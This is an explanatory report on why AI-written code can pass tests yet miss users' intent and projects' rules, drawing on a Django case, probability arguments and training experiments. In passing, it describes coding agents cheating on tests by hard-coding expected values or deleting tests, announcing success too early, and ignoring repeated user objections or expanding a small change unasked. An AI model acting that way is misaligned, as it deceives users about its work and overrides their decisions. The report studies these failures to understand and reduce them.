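# Why AI-written code can run correctly and still miss the user's intent and the project's rules

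## What it means for working code to miss its purpose

Misaligned code is code that parses, usually runs, and may pass its tests, but is not what the user meant or breaks a rule of the project it joins. The term describes the code, not any goals of the model that wrote it. Human programmers write misaligned code too. The subject has drawn new attention because language models now write a lot of software, and people usually grade that software by running tests, which cover only part of what a user or a project needs.

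### How a model writes code and an agent edits it

A large language model generates text, including code, one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, appends it and repeats. This process doesn't compile the code or check it against what the user wanted. The probabilities depend on the text so far and the model's training, so when the text leaves a choice open, the model tends to follow patterns from its training.

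A coding agent runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and finally the user's message. The model then either writes a reply or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes to the user instead of requesting another. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same kind of work into gathering context (searching files), taking action (editing them) and verifying results (running tests).

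The model's only information about the project comes from this prompt and whatever its training included. If no tool call opens a file, the file's current contents cannot shape the edit. The prompt's length is also limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The model also largely decides when the job is over. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work on an ordinary request stops when the company's model, Claude, judges the task complete or needs more context. An initial misreading can therefore persist to the end, because it also informs the final check.

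Developers keep code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every past change. Most repositories include a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with expected ones. Someone who notices a fault files an issue, also called a ticket. Someone who wants to fix it writes a patch, a set of edits, and submits it as a pull request. In code review, other developers read the patch and ask for changes, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Benchmarks for coding agents cover the first half of this process. SWE-bench, the best known, gives an agent a real issue from a project's past and runs tests on the resulting patch, but no reviewer reads it.

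### Five standards for a piece of code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add pagination to a long list of orders. The developer could require five things of the result, each harder to check than the one before.

1. The code parses. The brackets close and the keywords stand where the language's grammar allows them.
2. It runs. The page loads without an error.
3. It passes the tests. A test might load the list and confirm that only the first twenty orders appear.
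4. It does what the user meant. In one of the coding sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed, the agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down. The developer wanted separate pages to click through.
5. It fits the project. If the codebase already has a paging component that every other list uses, a second one written from scratch is a burden, however well it works.

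A computer can check the first three standards in seconds or minutes. Somebody has to find out what the user wanted to check the fourth, and somebody has to know the project to check the fifth. Code doesn't have to meet the standards in order, since a patch can follow every convention of a project and still fail a test, and a test can itself be wrong. The most troublesome misaligned code meets the first three standards, where the automatic checks stop, but neither of the last two.

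Several other failures look similar. An ordinary bug is a gap between the code and its author's own plan, such as a loop that stops one item early. Tang and colleagues call this "faulty implementation" and separate it from misread intent and violated constraints. Infinite scroll, by contrast, can work flawlessly even though the plan was wrong. A model can also call a function that does not exist, using a plausible name it made up. The program usually halts with an error when it reaches that line, so the code fails the second standard and the user finds out quickly.

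Deliberate cheating on tests is harder to separate from misaligned code, because it also passes the third standard and fails the fourth. A cheating patch exploits the tests, for example by returning the exact value a test checks for or by deleting the test. An agent can write misaligned code in a straightforward attempt at the task, without having seen the tests. Tang and colleagues also set aside inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent misstates how its work is going, such as by announcing success too early. The fault is then in the agent's message, but it can keep a user from noticing a fault in the code.

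### Instructions, intentions and constraints

For the fourth standard, it helps to distinguish the user's instruction (what they explicitly asked for) from their intention (what they actually wanted, including what they left unsaid). Tang and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction. Infinite scroll arguably satisfies the instruction to add pagination but misses the intention behind it. Agents also break plain instructions. In another of Tang and colleagues' cases, a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. A clarifying question might remedy the first case but not the second, where the request was already clear.

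The fifth standard concerns project constraints, which hold whether or not the user mentions them. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a design constraint from an international standard on software requirements, which describes it as a fixed limit on the designer's options. The paper gives the example of a project in which certain methods must pass errors up to the code that called them and never handle them locally. A patch that handles the error locally can pass every test and still be rejected.

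Where a constraint is recorded matters a great deal to an agent. The user may state it in the request, or the project may document it in the repository, in a contributor guide or an instruction file for coding agents such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Other constraints seem to be known only to the maintainers. Tests rarely encode these, but Yu and colleagues found many of them in old code-review discussions. They are hard to reuse in that form because one comment may mix several constraints, and the reasons for a single rule may be scattered over several pull requests.

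### A worked example: duplicate choices in Django

Django is a widely used framework for building websites in Python, and it works with several database systems. It can fill a form's drop-down menu from the rows of a database table, and a setting called `limit_choices_to` restricts which rows appear. For years, this setting could make the same row appear more than once. A user, mattimustang, gave a simple case in *ForeignKey with m2m filter can duplicate foreign model entries in ModelForm/ModelChoiceField*. A machine named proxy1 belongs to two groups, "Socks Proxy" and "Web Proxy". If the developer limits the menu to machines in either group, proxy1 appears twice, because the database joins the table of machines to the table of groups and returns one row per match.

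Wesseling reported the same flaw in a second ticket, *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*. Its description is a single sentence about duplicate options and a pointer to a test. Another commenter added that picking one of the duplicates could crash the form. The fix looked easy. Wesseling's patch, *limit_ForeignKey.3.patch*, appended one call, `.distinct()`, to the query that fills the menu. It also included a test in which two related records match the same option and the option must appear exactly once.

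Luke Plant, a Django maintainer, committed a fix of this kind but reverted it shortly before the release of Django 1.3 because of a report from urandom in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*. `distinct()` removes duplicates by having the database compare whole rows, but PostgreSQL cannot compare values in "point" columns this way, so any such query on a table with a point column failed with an error. Erin Kelly added in the same discussion that Oracle's database also rejects these queries when the table contains long text fields. Wesseling's line applied to every menu of this type, including those that had never shown a duplicate, so it could break forms that had been working.

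The project then spent years looking for something better. Plant suggested removing the duplicates in Python, after the database had returned them. Another maintainer disliked a patch that did so, and also asked why no test reproduced the failure that had forced the revert. Wesseling answered that it was hard to test, since it arose only where PostgreSQL could not compare the values. When a new pull request finally reopened the question, as Yu and colleagues recount, reviewers weighed `distinct()`, `dict.fromkeys()` (a Python idiom that drops repeats from a list) and `Exists()`, and chose `Exists()`. Reduced to essentials, the first and last of these produce the following queries:

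```sql
-- distinct(): join the tables, then compare whole rows and drop repeats
SELECT DISTINCT machine.*
FROM machine
JOIN membership ON membership.machine_id = machine.id
JOIN team ON team.id = membership.team_id
WHERE team.name IN ('Socks Proxy', 'Web Proxy');

-- Exists(): keep a machine if at least one matching group exists
SELECT machine.*
FROM machine
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM membership
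  JOIN team ON team.id = membership.team_id
  WHERE membership.machine_id = machine.id
    AND team.name IN ('Socks Proxy', 'Web Proxy')
);
```

The second query never duplicates rows, so the database doesn't have to compare points to remove duplicates. However, Achtemichuk (2021), in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, reported that the new query took about 25 seconds on a table of 3.4 million users under MySQL 5.7. A maintainer could not reproduce the slowdown on MySQL 8 and closed the ticket. The project chose `Exists()` after weighing several imperfect options. Design constraints typically come from choices like this, which is part of why they are hard to write as tests.

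This issue is in SWE-bench, and Yu and colleagues use it to motivate SWE-SHIELD, their benchmark for such constraints. They gave it to Live-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model they counted among the most advanced. The agent wrote the `distinct()` version and passed all of SWE-bench's tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that the project would not have accepted the patch. They infer this from the review history rather than from a maintainer's verdict on this patch, but the history supports it well, because the project had already merged the same idea once and then removed it. They acknowledge that they simplify that history. In their account, the first patch was merged quickly and then failed to handle duplicates properly on PostgreSQL, whereas the tickets show a long wait before the merge and queries that failed outright after it.

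For a user with a point column, a query that crashes on PostgreSQL is simply a bug. But the patch did exactly what it was designed to do, and on many databases it would keep doing so indefinitely. It was unacceptable because this project had committed to working across database systems and with column types that its users define themselves. In an application tied to one database with only ordinary columns, the same line might be a good fix. A human contributor and a human maintainer had made the same mistake first, but by the time of the benchmark's version of the issue, the project had a record of what went wrong.

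### Four points at which a requirement can be lost

Between a person's purpose and a finished patch, a requirement can drop out in four places.

1. It was never written. The user left it unsaid, or the maintainers carry it in their heads, and no amount of searching will turn it up. The agent can only ask or guess.
2. It was written but not read. The rule sits in a guide, an old ticket or a neighbouring file, and the agent did not open it.
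3. It was read but later dropped. The text entered the prompt early in a long session, and compaction left it out of the shorter version.
4. It was in view but not followed. The text was in the prompt when the model wrote the code, and the code contradicts it anyway. Tang and colleagues describe agents that went on ignoring a request, for instance to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, even after the developer had objected repeatedly.

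The Django patch shows how hard it can be to place a failure on this list. The issue's description does not mention PostgreSQL, so the requirement may seem unwritten, but the message on the commit that reverted the first fix includes the reason and the ticket number. Searching the project's history for that number would have found the message. Plant also noted that Django used `distinct()` in other places, probably with the same weakness, so an agent that followed the surrounding code could have found a precedent for the wrong answer. This patch could have come from an agent that never looked at the history or from one that read the commit message and disregarded it, and distinguishing the two requires the log of the agent's tool calls.

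## Theory: why a request and its tests leave many programs open

The agent's `distinct()` patch and the `Exists()` patch that Django's maintainers chose both pass SWE-bench's tests for that issue, so the test results don't show why only one was acceptable. Such cases should be common, because a request in ordinary language fits many programs and tests rarely rule out all the wrong ones. The model still has to write one program, so tendencies learned in training and the text in the prompt determine the remaining choices. Passing the tests doesn't show whether the result is what the user and the project's maintainers wanted. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several answers and isn't enough to choose between them.

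### One request, several programs

Take a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could become 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that occurred twice. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, add the question of order, since the result could keep the original order or run from smallest to largest. Three short Python functions cover these readings:

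```python
def keep_first(xs):      # one copy of each, original order
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

def keep_sorted(xs):     # one copy of each, ascending order
    return sorted(set(xs))

def drop_repeated(xs):   # no value that occurs more than once
    return [x for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1]
```

Suppose the only test checks that 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3. It rules out `drop_repeated`, but the other two pass. A test on 3, 1, 3, 2 would distinguish them. Now suppose the project already has a function `unique()` that returns the same output as `keep_first` for every input, and the maintainers want everyone to call it. No test of outputs can distinguish `unique()` from `keep_first`.

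A longer request would leave fewer programs open, but Mitsui (2026) observes in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that a requirement that settled every open question would itself be the program.

### What a pass rate measures

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write I(d) for the set of programs that fit a task description d, and treat the intended program as one member of it. In a real project several programs may be fine, so it helps to define two more sets. Let Pass(T) contain every program that passes all the tests in a suite T. Let A contain the programs in Pass(T) that the user and the maintainers would also accept. (A faulty test can shut out a good program, which this definition leaves aside.) Then, for a program that a model writes:

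```
P(in A) = P(in Pass(T)) × P(in A, given that it is in Pass(T))
```

A pass rate estimates only P(in Pass(T)), the probability that a patch passes the tests. For example, agent X might pass on 80% of tasks, with 60% of its passing patches acceptable, while agent Y passes on 70%, with 90% acceptable. X would rank higher on the benchmark, but Y would produce acceptable code on 63% of tasks, compared with 48% for X.

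How much larger Pass(T) is than A depends on the tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the patches that passed the tests and the patches that were correct for SPR and Prophet, two repair programs from before the era of language models. Both programs fixed bugs by trying many small edits until one passed the tests. The benchmark held 69 real defects from eight open-source projects, and for 45 of them the search space contained no correct patch. For the rest, passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. PHP was the exception, with a ratio only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had about ten times as many tests as any other project's.

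These ratios don't give the odds that a language model's passing patch is wrong, because the model doesn't pick at random from a space of edits. They do show that selecting a correct patch must depend mostly on something other than the tests. Prophet used a ranking learned from past human patches, and its first passing patch was correct for 15 defects, compared with 11 for SPR, which used hand-written rules.

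Better test suites narrow the gap but may not close it. Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that a program has far too many possible inputs for any sample of them to prove it correct. Whoever writes the tests may also overlook a decision the request leaves open. Mitsui built 40 tasks, each deliberately leaving one decision open, and had three models write 600 test suites from the requirements. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished between the two possible readings.

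### Two illustrations

Both of these examples use made-up numbers, to show how good guesses and visible evidence can still lead to the wrong program.

A user asks for a button that exports orders to a spreadsheet. The request leaves open whether to include cancelled orders, which time zone the dates use, whether prices include tax and how to sort the rows. Suppose the usual answer to each question has an 80% chance of being what the user wants, and the four choices are independent. A model that picks the usual answers would then get all four right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of the time. Most exports would have at least one thing the user didn't want, even though each guess was likely to be right. To get all four right 80% of the time, the model would have to be right about 95% of the time on each.

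The other example concerns a project's own helper function. A common idiom, `dict.fromkeys()`, competes with `unique()`, and from training alone the idiom starts at odds of 50 to 1. The agent then sees code that favours the helper by 20 to 1, meaning that such code is 20 times as likely to appear in a project where `unique()` is the right choice. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence:

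```
50/1 × 1/20 = 2.5/1
```

The idiom is still more likely, at 2.5 to 1, or about 71%, so a system that always took the likelier option would write it every time. Another independent clue of the same strength, perhaps a line in the instruction file, would shift the odds to 8 to 1 for the helper. But if the agent never opens a file that uses `unique()`, the odds stay at 50 to 1 for the idiom.

Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule, in logarithms, to model how examples in a prompt change a model's behaviour. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with biased coins, that models updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule and that their errors came mainly from poor starting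 odds. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models often became too confident as the number of flips grew.

Liang and colleagues kept a vague coding request fixed and used three visible tests to indicate a rule that the models seldom chose by default. The best model followed the rule 70% of the time, compared with 100% when the request stated it explicitly.

### How training sets the starting odds

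In pretraining, a model predicts existing text token by token. Its penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, in some context, programmers write the idiom with frequency q and something else the rest of the time. The average penalty is then

```
−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)
```

which is lowest when p = q. So the best the model can do is match how often people write each thing, whether or not it is the better code. A helper from one company's private repository may not occur in the training text at all. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from this kind of reasoning that the probability of an answer would affect models even on tasks with one definite right answer.

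A model's prediction also depends on the context. If the prompt includes ten neighbouring files that call `unique()`, a good model should predict that the next file will too. Models default to common patterns mainly when the prompt contains little evidence against them.

Developers then train coding models further with reinforcement learning: the model writes many programs, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on tests, all passing programs earn the same. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out the ideal result for a common version of this training, which also penalises the model for drifting away from its original probabilities:

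```
p_new(x) = p_old(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z
```

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two programs have the same reward, dividing one equation by the other leaves only the ratio of their old probabilities. A model that was 50 times as likely to write the idiom as the alternative before this training is still 50 times as likely to do so afterwards. The algebra holds for any reward, although Korbak and colleagues had goals such as inoffensive text in mind, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps. Real training only approximates this ideal. Without the penalty, nothing in the reward keeps the odds at their old value, so they could drift in either direction.

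*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if a system optimises a score covering only some of the things people care about, and the others compete with these for resources, the others fall to their minimum. This could happen with code if, say, reading the contributor guide used up steps that the agent needed to pass the tests. But the theorem assumes a score that keeps rising as the measured things improve, and a pass-or-fail reward stops rising once the tests pass. It is therefore safer to assume that such a reward neither favours nor penalises what the tests omit.

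### Naur on knowledge that documents leave out

Peter Naur made a related argument about human programmers in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He holds that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, rather than the program's text. He takes the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows how its parts correspond to the outside world, why each part is the way it is, and where a new feature would fit. Knowing where a feature would fit depends on recognising that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thinks that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can the resemblance between faces or the tastes of wines.

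The main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, long design notes and access to group A for advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure and that ignored existing facilities the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted the problem instantly and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance, and after about ten years their additions had left the original structure visible but useless.

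Group B's proposals would presumably have worked, which puts them in Pass(T) but not in A. Naur draws almost the same distinction. Programmers can usually make a change "in many different ways, all correct" if judged only by the program's text and behaviour, but only some of those ways fit the theory.

Naur goes further and claims that no documentation could convey the theory, so a new team can't rebuild it from documents alone. The compiler example doesn't establish that. The relevant facilities were documented and group B failed to use them, so clearer documents might have helped. For coding agents, it is enough to make the weaker claim that an agent working from text doesn't have knowledge nobody has written down.

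Some recent authors are more hopeful about what can be written down. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-composed prose can convey a program's theory very effectively. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, puts more trust in code, which can hold knowledge outside any one person's mind and which a machine can check by running it. But code often omits the reasons behind it. Django's `Exists()` query records the maintainers' choice but not why they had given up on `distinct()`. A test with a PostgreSQL point column would have preserved the reason in a form a machine can check, but Wesseling had called the failure hard to test.

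*Epistemological Debt* (2026) defines its title term as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer currently has a theory of. Naur described programs whose theory was lost when the team broke up, but a team that accepts agents' code without studying it could accumulate this debt even if nobody leaves.

### Turning intent into something a machine can check

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants to address the problem by translating informal intent into formal specifications. The simplest specifications are single tests. Contracts are stronger because they state conditions that must hold whenever a function runs. With a full logical specification, a verifier can prove a program correct for every possible input, and some specialised languages let a tool generate correct code directly from the specification. Stronger specifications rule out more wrong programs but take more work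 to write. Lahiri argues that this work is now worthwhile because agents produce code faster than people can review it, and because the same models can draft the specifications.

Suppose the user wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once. Lahiri expresses this as two conditions: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. `keep_first` and `keep_sorted` violate these conditions on any list with a repeat, whereas a test covers only one list. The conditions still allow more than one program. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the output 4, 3, 1, 1 meets both conditions, although it is in reverse order and repeats a number.

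Only the user can settle whether a specification is right, and Lahiri regards this as the central bottleneck. A partial solution is to use example inputs and outputs to measure whether a specification accepts correct results (soundness) and rejects incorrect ones (completeness). Expert reviewers had rated one specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong, but an automated check found that returning an empty list always satisfied it.

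A user can settle an open question with little work. In Mitsui's method, a model identifies the question and writes two throwaway programs that differ on it. If the programs give different results for some input, the user picks the result they want, and that choice becomes both an instruction and a test.

These methods are most developed for small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists changes to existing code as an open problem, because the intent then includes everything the current program does and should keep doing. No condition on outputs can enforce a rule such as "call `unique()`". A tool that inspects source code could, but only after somebody has stated the rule.

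### Objections to the argument

The 41% figure assumes independent choices, but real choices are often correlated. A model that recognises an accountant's export may get all four details right together. If the choices always succeed or fail together, the figure rises to 80%. If no export contains more than one mistake, it drops to 20%, because each choice is then wrong in a different fifth of the exports. So the exact figure means little, but correlation cannot raise it above 80%.

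A separate problem is that repeated attempts at a vague request often agree, so running a model several times may not expose the open question. Richter and Papadakis tested three models from 2025 on short Python tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, ten attempts produced programs with identical results on every test input in 50% to 73% of tasks. In 23% to 55% of tasks, all ten agreed and were wrong. Even in the original benchmark, whose descriptions were supposed to be clear, one task asks for the largest value in a list of mixed types. The models kept returning the largest number, while the tests expected the largest integer.

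A more serious objection is that an agent in a repository has much more evidence than a one-line request. Neighbouring files, tests and old commits might favour the helper by 1,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, in which case the idiom's initial advantage hardly matters. This weakens the argument considerably for a tidy project with consistent habits. But the agent must still open the right files and act on them, and the surrounding code can be a bad guide, as Django's other uses of `distinct()` were.

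An agent may also read existing code and still not reuse it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks in real Python libraries, where the reference solutions to later tasks built on functions from earlier ones. The agents opened almost all of the relevant functions they had written earlier, but called only 67% to 86% of them. Some of those omissions may be harmless, since a different solution may not need the same functions.

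Stronger models do infer more of what people leave unsaid. Liang and colleagues measured how often models followed whichever of two rules the tests showed. An older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 11% of the time, and a newer, larger one 66%. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often guessed unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and that this behaviour was more likely to degrade when developers updated the model. Models should keep getting better at inferring anything that a careful reader could work out from the project. But a better model can't help when people who want different things would write the same words in the same project. If 80% of them want cancelled orders left out and 20% want them in, the best possible guesser is right 80% of the time, and only more information from the user can improve on that.

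Human newcomers have the same problem. Group B had it even with the documentation, and Django's maintainers merged the `distinct()` fix themselves. So this argument is no reason to expect better code from a person who has only the same request and files. People usually have more, because they can ask a colleague and remember the answer next month. Naur thought such contact essential and compared it to learning a musical instrument under a teacher. An agent can ask questions too, but it starts its next session with only what the harness or a person has saved as text.

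## Experiments on habits that models learn in training

The 50-to-1 odds in favour of the common idiom were made up, but researchers can test the idea behind them. They can give a model information that contradicts what it learned in training and check which its output follows. They can also change the training itself, usually the reward, and compare the resulting models. Retraining gives better evidence about causes, but it is expensive, so the work described here uses fairly small open models.

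### Functions that changed after training ended

A software library's interface sets its functions' names, the arguments they take and what they return. New releases change interfaces, but a model's training data stops at a fixed date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 interface changes that popular Python libraries released after December 2023. In 45 cases, the library removed a function, or marked it for removal, and recommended a replacement. Another 128 changes altered an existing function's name, arguments or return value, and 97 added a new function.

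The experiment covered 11 models whose training data ended before these releases. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a short program that used the changed function. The prompt always described the change in words, and in some runs it also included the function's documentation.

With only the description, on average 75% of the programs used the change in some way, and 43% of those ran. Documentation raised these averages to 93% and 66%. The paper's counts imply that the share of all attempts that both used the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58%.

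One failure involves NumPy, a library for numerical work, which added a function called `unique_values` in 2024. The prompt named the function and included its documentation, but GPT-4o mini wrote, in essence:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)   # calls the older function, np.unique
```

The prompt asked for the new function, but the model used that function's name as a variable and called the old function. The line runs and finds the unique values, so a test of the output would probably pass.

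Models had the most trouble with altered functions. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted such a change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most directly with what the model remembers. The remaining failures fit this explanation. When models missed an alteration entirely, their most common error was to call the right function but ignore the change to its arguments.

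Habit doesn't explain every failure, though. In the best set-up, the models reasoned first and then checked their code against the documentation, which raised the share that ran from 66% to 74%. The documentation was already in the prompt, so some of the earlier errors came from failing to apply it. Nearly half of the crashes that remained were unrelated to the change, and many were plain syntax errors. The experiment also didn't include functions that stayed the same for comparison, so it can't show how much the conflict itself lowered performance.

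### Functions the model had never learned

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of documentation helps a model most. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and their main benchmark had 1,670 tasks on 856 new or altered functions. They kept a task only if the model had failed it three times without documentation, so its near-zero score without documentation results from how they selected the tasks. To pass, a program had to call the intended function in the same way as a reference solution.

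Only 3% of programs passed when the model was given a prose explanation of how the function works. The pass rate was 43% with the function's name and arguments, 50% with its source code, 67% with examples of its use, and 71% with all four together. Adding the list of arguments to the examples raised the pass rate from 61% to 71% for altered functions but made almost no difference for new ones. If an example doesn't show what has changed, the model can fall back on the old usage.

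These figures assume that somebody has found the right page. When a search tool supplied the five closest matches instead, the pass rate with all four kinds of documentation fell from 71% to 51%. On a subset of 960 tasks where the search found the right function, the pass rate was still 6 points lower than with the documentation supplied directly. The search may have returned only part of the material, or the other results may have distracted the model.

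Liu, Peng and colleagues also trained the model on one set of functions and tested it on others. Two forms of this training raised the pass rate from 71% to 83% and 85% when the model had documentation, but neither got above 2.3% when it didn't. So the training taught the model to use documentation better, but the model still needed it. Some of the gain came because the trained models wrote their own version of the function in only 0.3% of the test tasks, compared with 6.9% for the original model. Training can therefore make a model more likely to use existing code, at least when it has the documentation.

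### When a plus sign means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* by changing the programming language itself. They gave 11 models short programs in a small version of C, with formal rules stating what each symbol does, and asked them to predict the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, unfamiliar characters from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual symbols.

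Both versions require the model to follow the supplied rules, but only the swapped one conflicts with what it has learned. This table gives the share of correct predictions on 162 short programs that people had adapted from coding exercises:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
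| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Most models did far worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, which suggests that their trouble came largely from the old meanings rather than from a general difficulty with formal rules. They could also read the notation, since most matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test. The notation used in the prompt still mattered, as QwQ scored 71% on swapped meanings when the rules were written in a coarser notation.

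Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame even a very strong habit, but did so less well on long programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings and 39% with the swapped ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested how well models predict what code does, which is only part of writing it. A similar conflict can arise in a project that gives a familiar operator or function name its own meaning.

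### Word frequency as a fallback

Inside a model, the prediction for the next token is a long list of numbers, or vector. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that one direction in this space roughly encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. They measured how far a prediction points in that direction and called the result λ. In simplified form:

```
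P(token) ∝ (frequency of token)^λ × (support from the context)
```

The token's general frequency has full weight at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. A negative λ favours rare tokens. The pattern appeared in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters.

On 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. Length alone didn't explain the fall, because λ stayed high in a passage with shuffled tokens. When the researchers joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally relied less on frequency. Lowering λ improved a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, and raising it made them worse.

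This supports the Bayesian account, in which evidence in the prompt gradually outweighs the starting odds. But relying on overall word frequency is a much cruder habit than preferring a particular idiom. In the middle of a Python file, a model may rely very little on general frequency and still strongly favor `dict.fromkeys()`, because the surrounding code makes that idiom likely. In the swapped-operator experiment, the prompt was full of relevant information, and most models still treated `+` as addition.

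### How reinforcement learning from unit tests works

Unit tests are small tests of individual pieces of code. Developers of coding models often use them as a reward, and a common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It works as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as a faulty function to repair.
2. The model writes several answers, say six.
3. The training program runs the tests on each answer. An answer that passes them all earns 1, and any other earns 0.
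4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If two of the six pass, the average is 0.33, so each passing answer scores +1.41 and each failing one −0.71.
5. It adjusts the model so that tokens in answers with positive scores become more likely and tokens in the others less likely.
6. It repeats this with new tasks.

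The score applies to the whole answer. If one passing answer corrects a single line and another makes the same correction but also rewrites nine good lines, both score +1.41, and training reinforces the nine needless edits along with the useful one. If all six answers pass, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, however much they differ in quality. In theory, such a reward neither favours nor penalises qualities that the tests don't check, and real training could shift those qualities in either direction.

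### PreciseCoder and unnecessary edits

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, looked for such a drift. They trained three open Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 5,274 tasks that involved repairing a program with a single faulty line, and tested them on 1,205 separate tasks. They also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, so the right response was to change nothing.

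Some models trained on the tests alone. Others trained on a combined reward that also took account of which edits were necessary. To find out, the training program puts the model's edit into a copy of the program that is otherwise correct and runs the tests. It then looks for the smallest part of the edit that still repairs the fault. *Precision* is the share of edited lines that were needed, and *recall* is the share of faults repaired. The combined reward is

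```
reward = 2/3 × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F1
```

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either one is low. For a passing program, recall counts as 1. A repair that edits only the faulty line therefore earns 1.00. A passing repair that edits ten lines and needed one has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, so it earns about 0.73. In practice the training program standardises the two parts separately within each group of answers before adding them, which keeps passing the tests more important than making a neat edit.

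| Model and added training | Passed tests | Edited lines that were needed | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| 9B, none | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% |
| 9B, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
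| 27B, none | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

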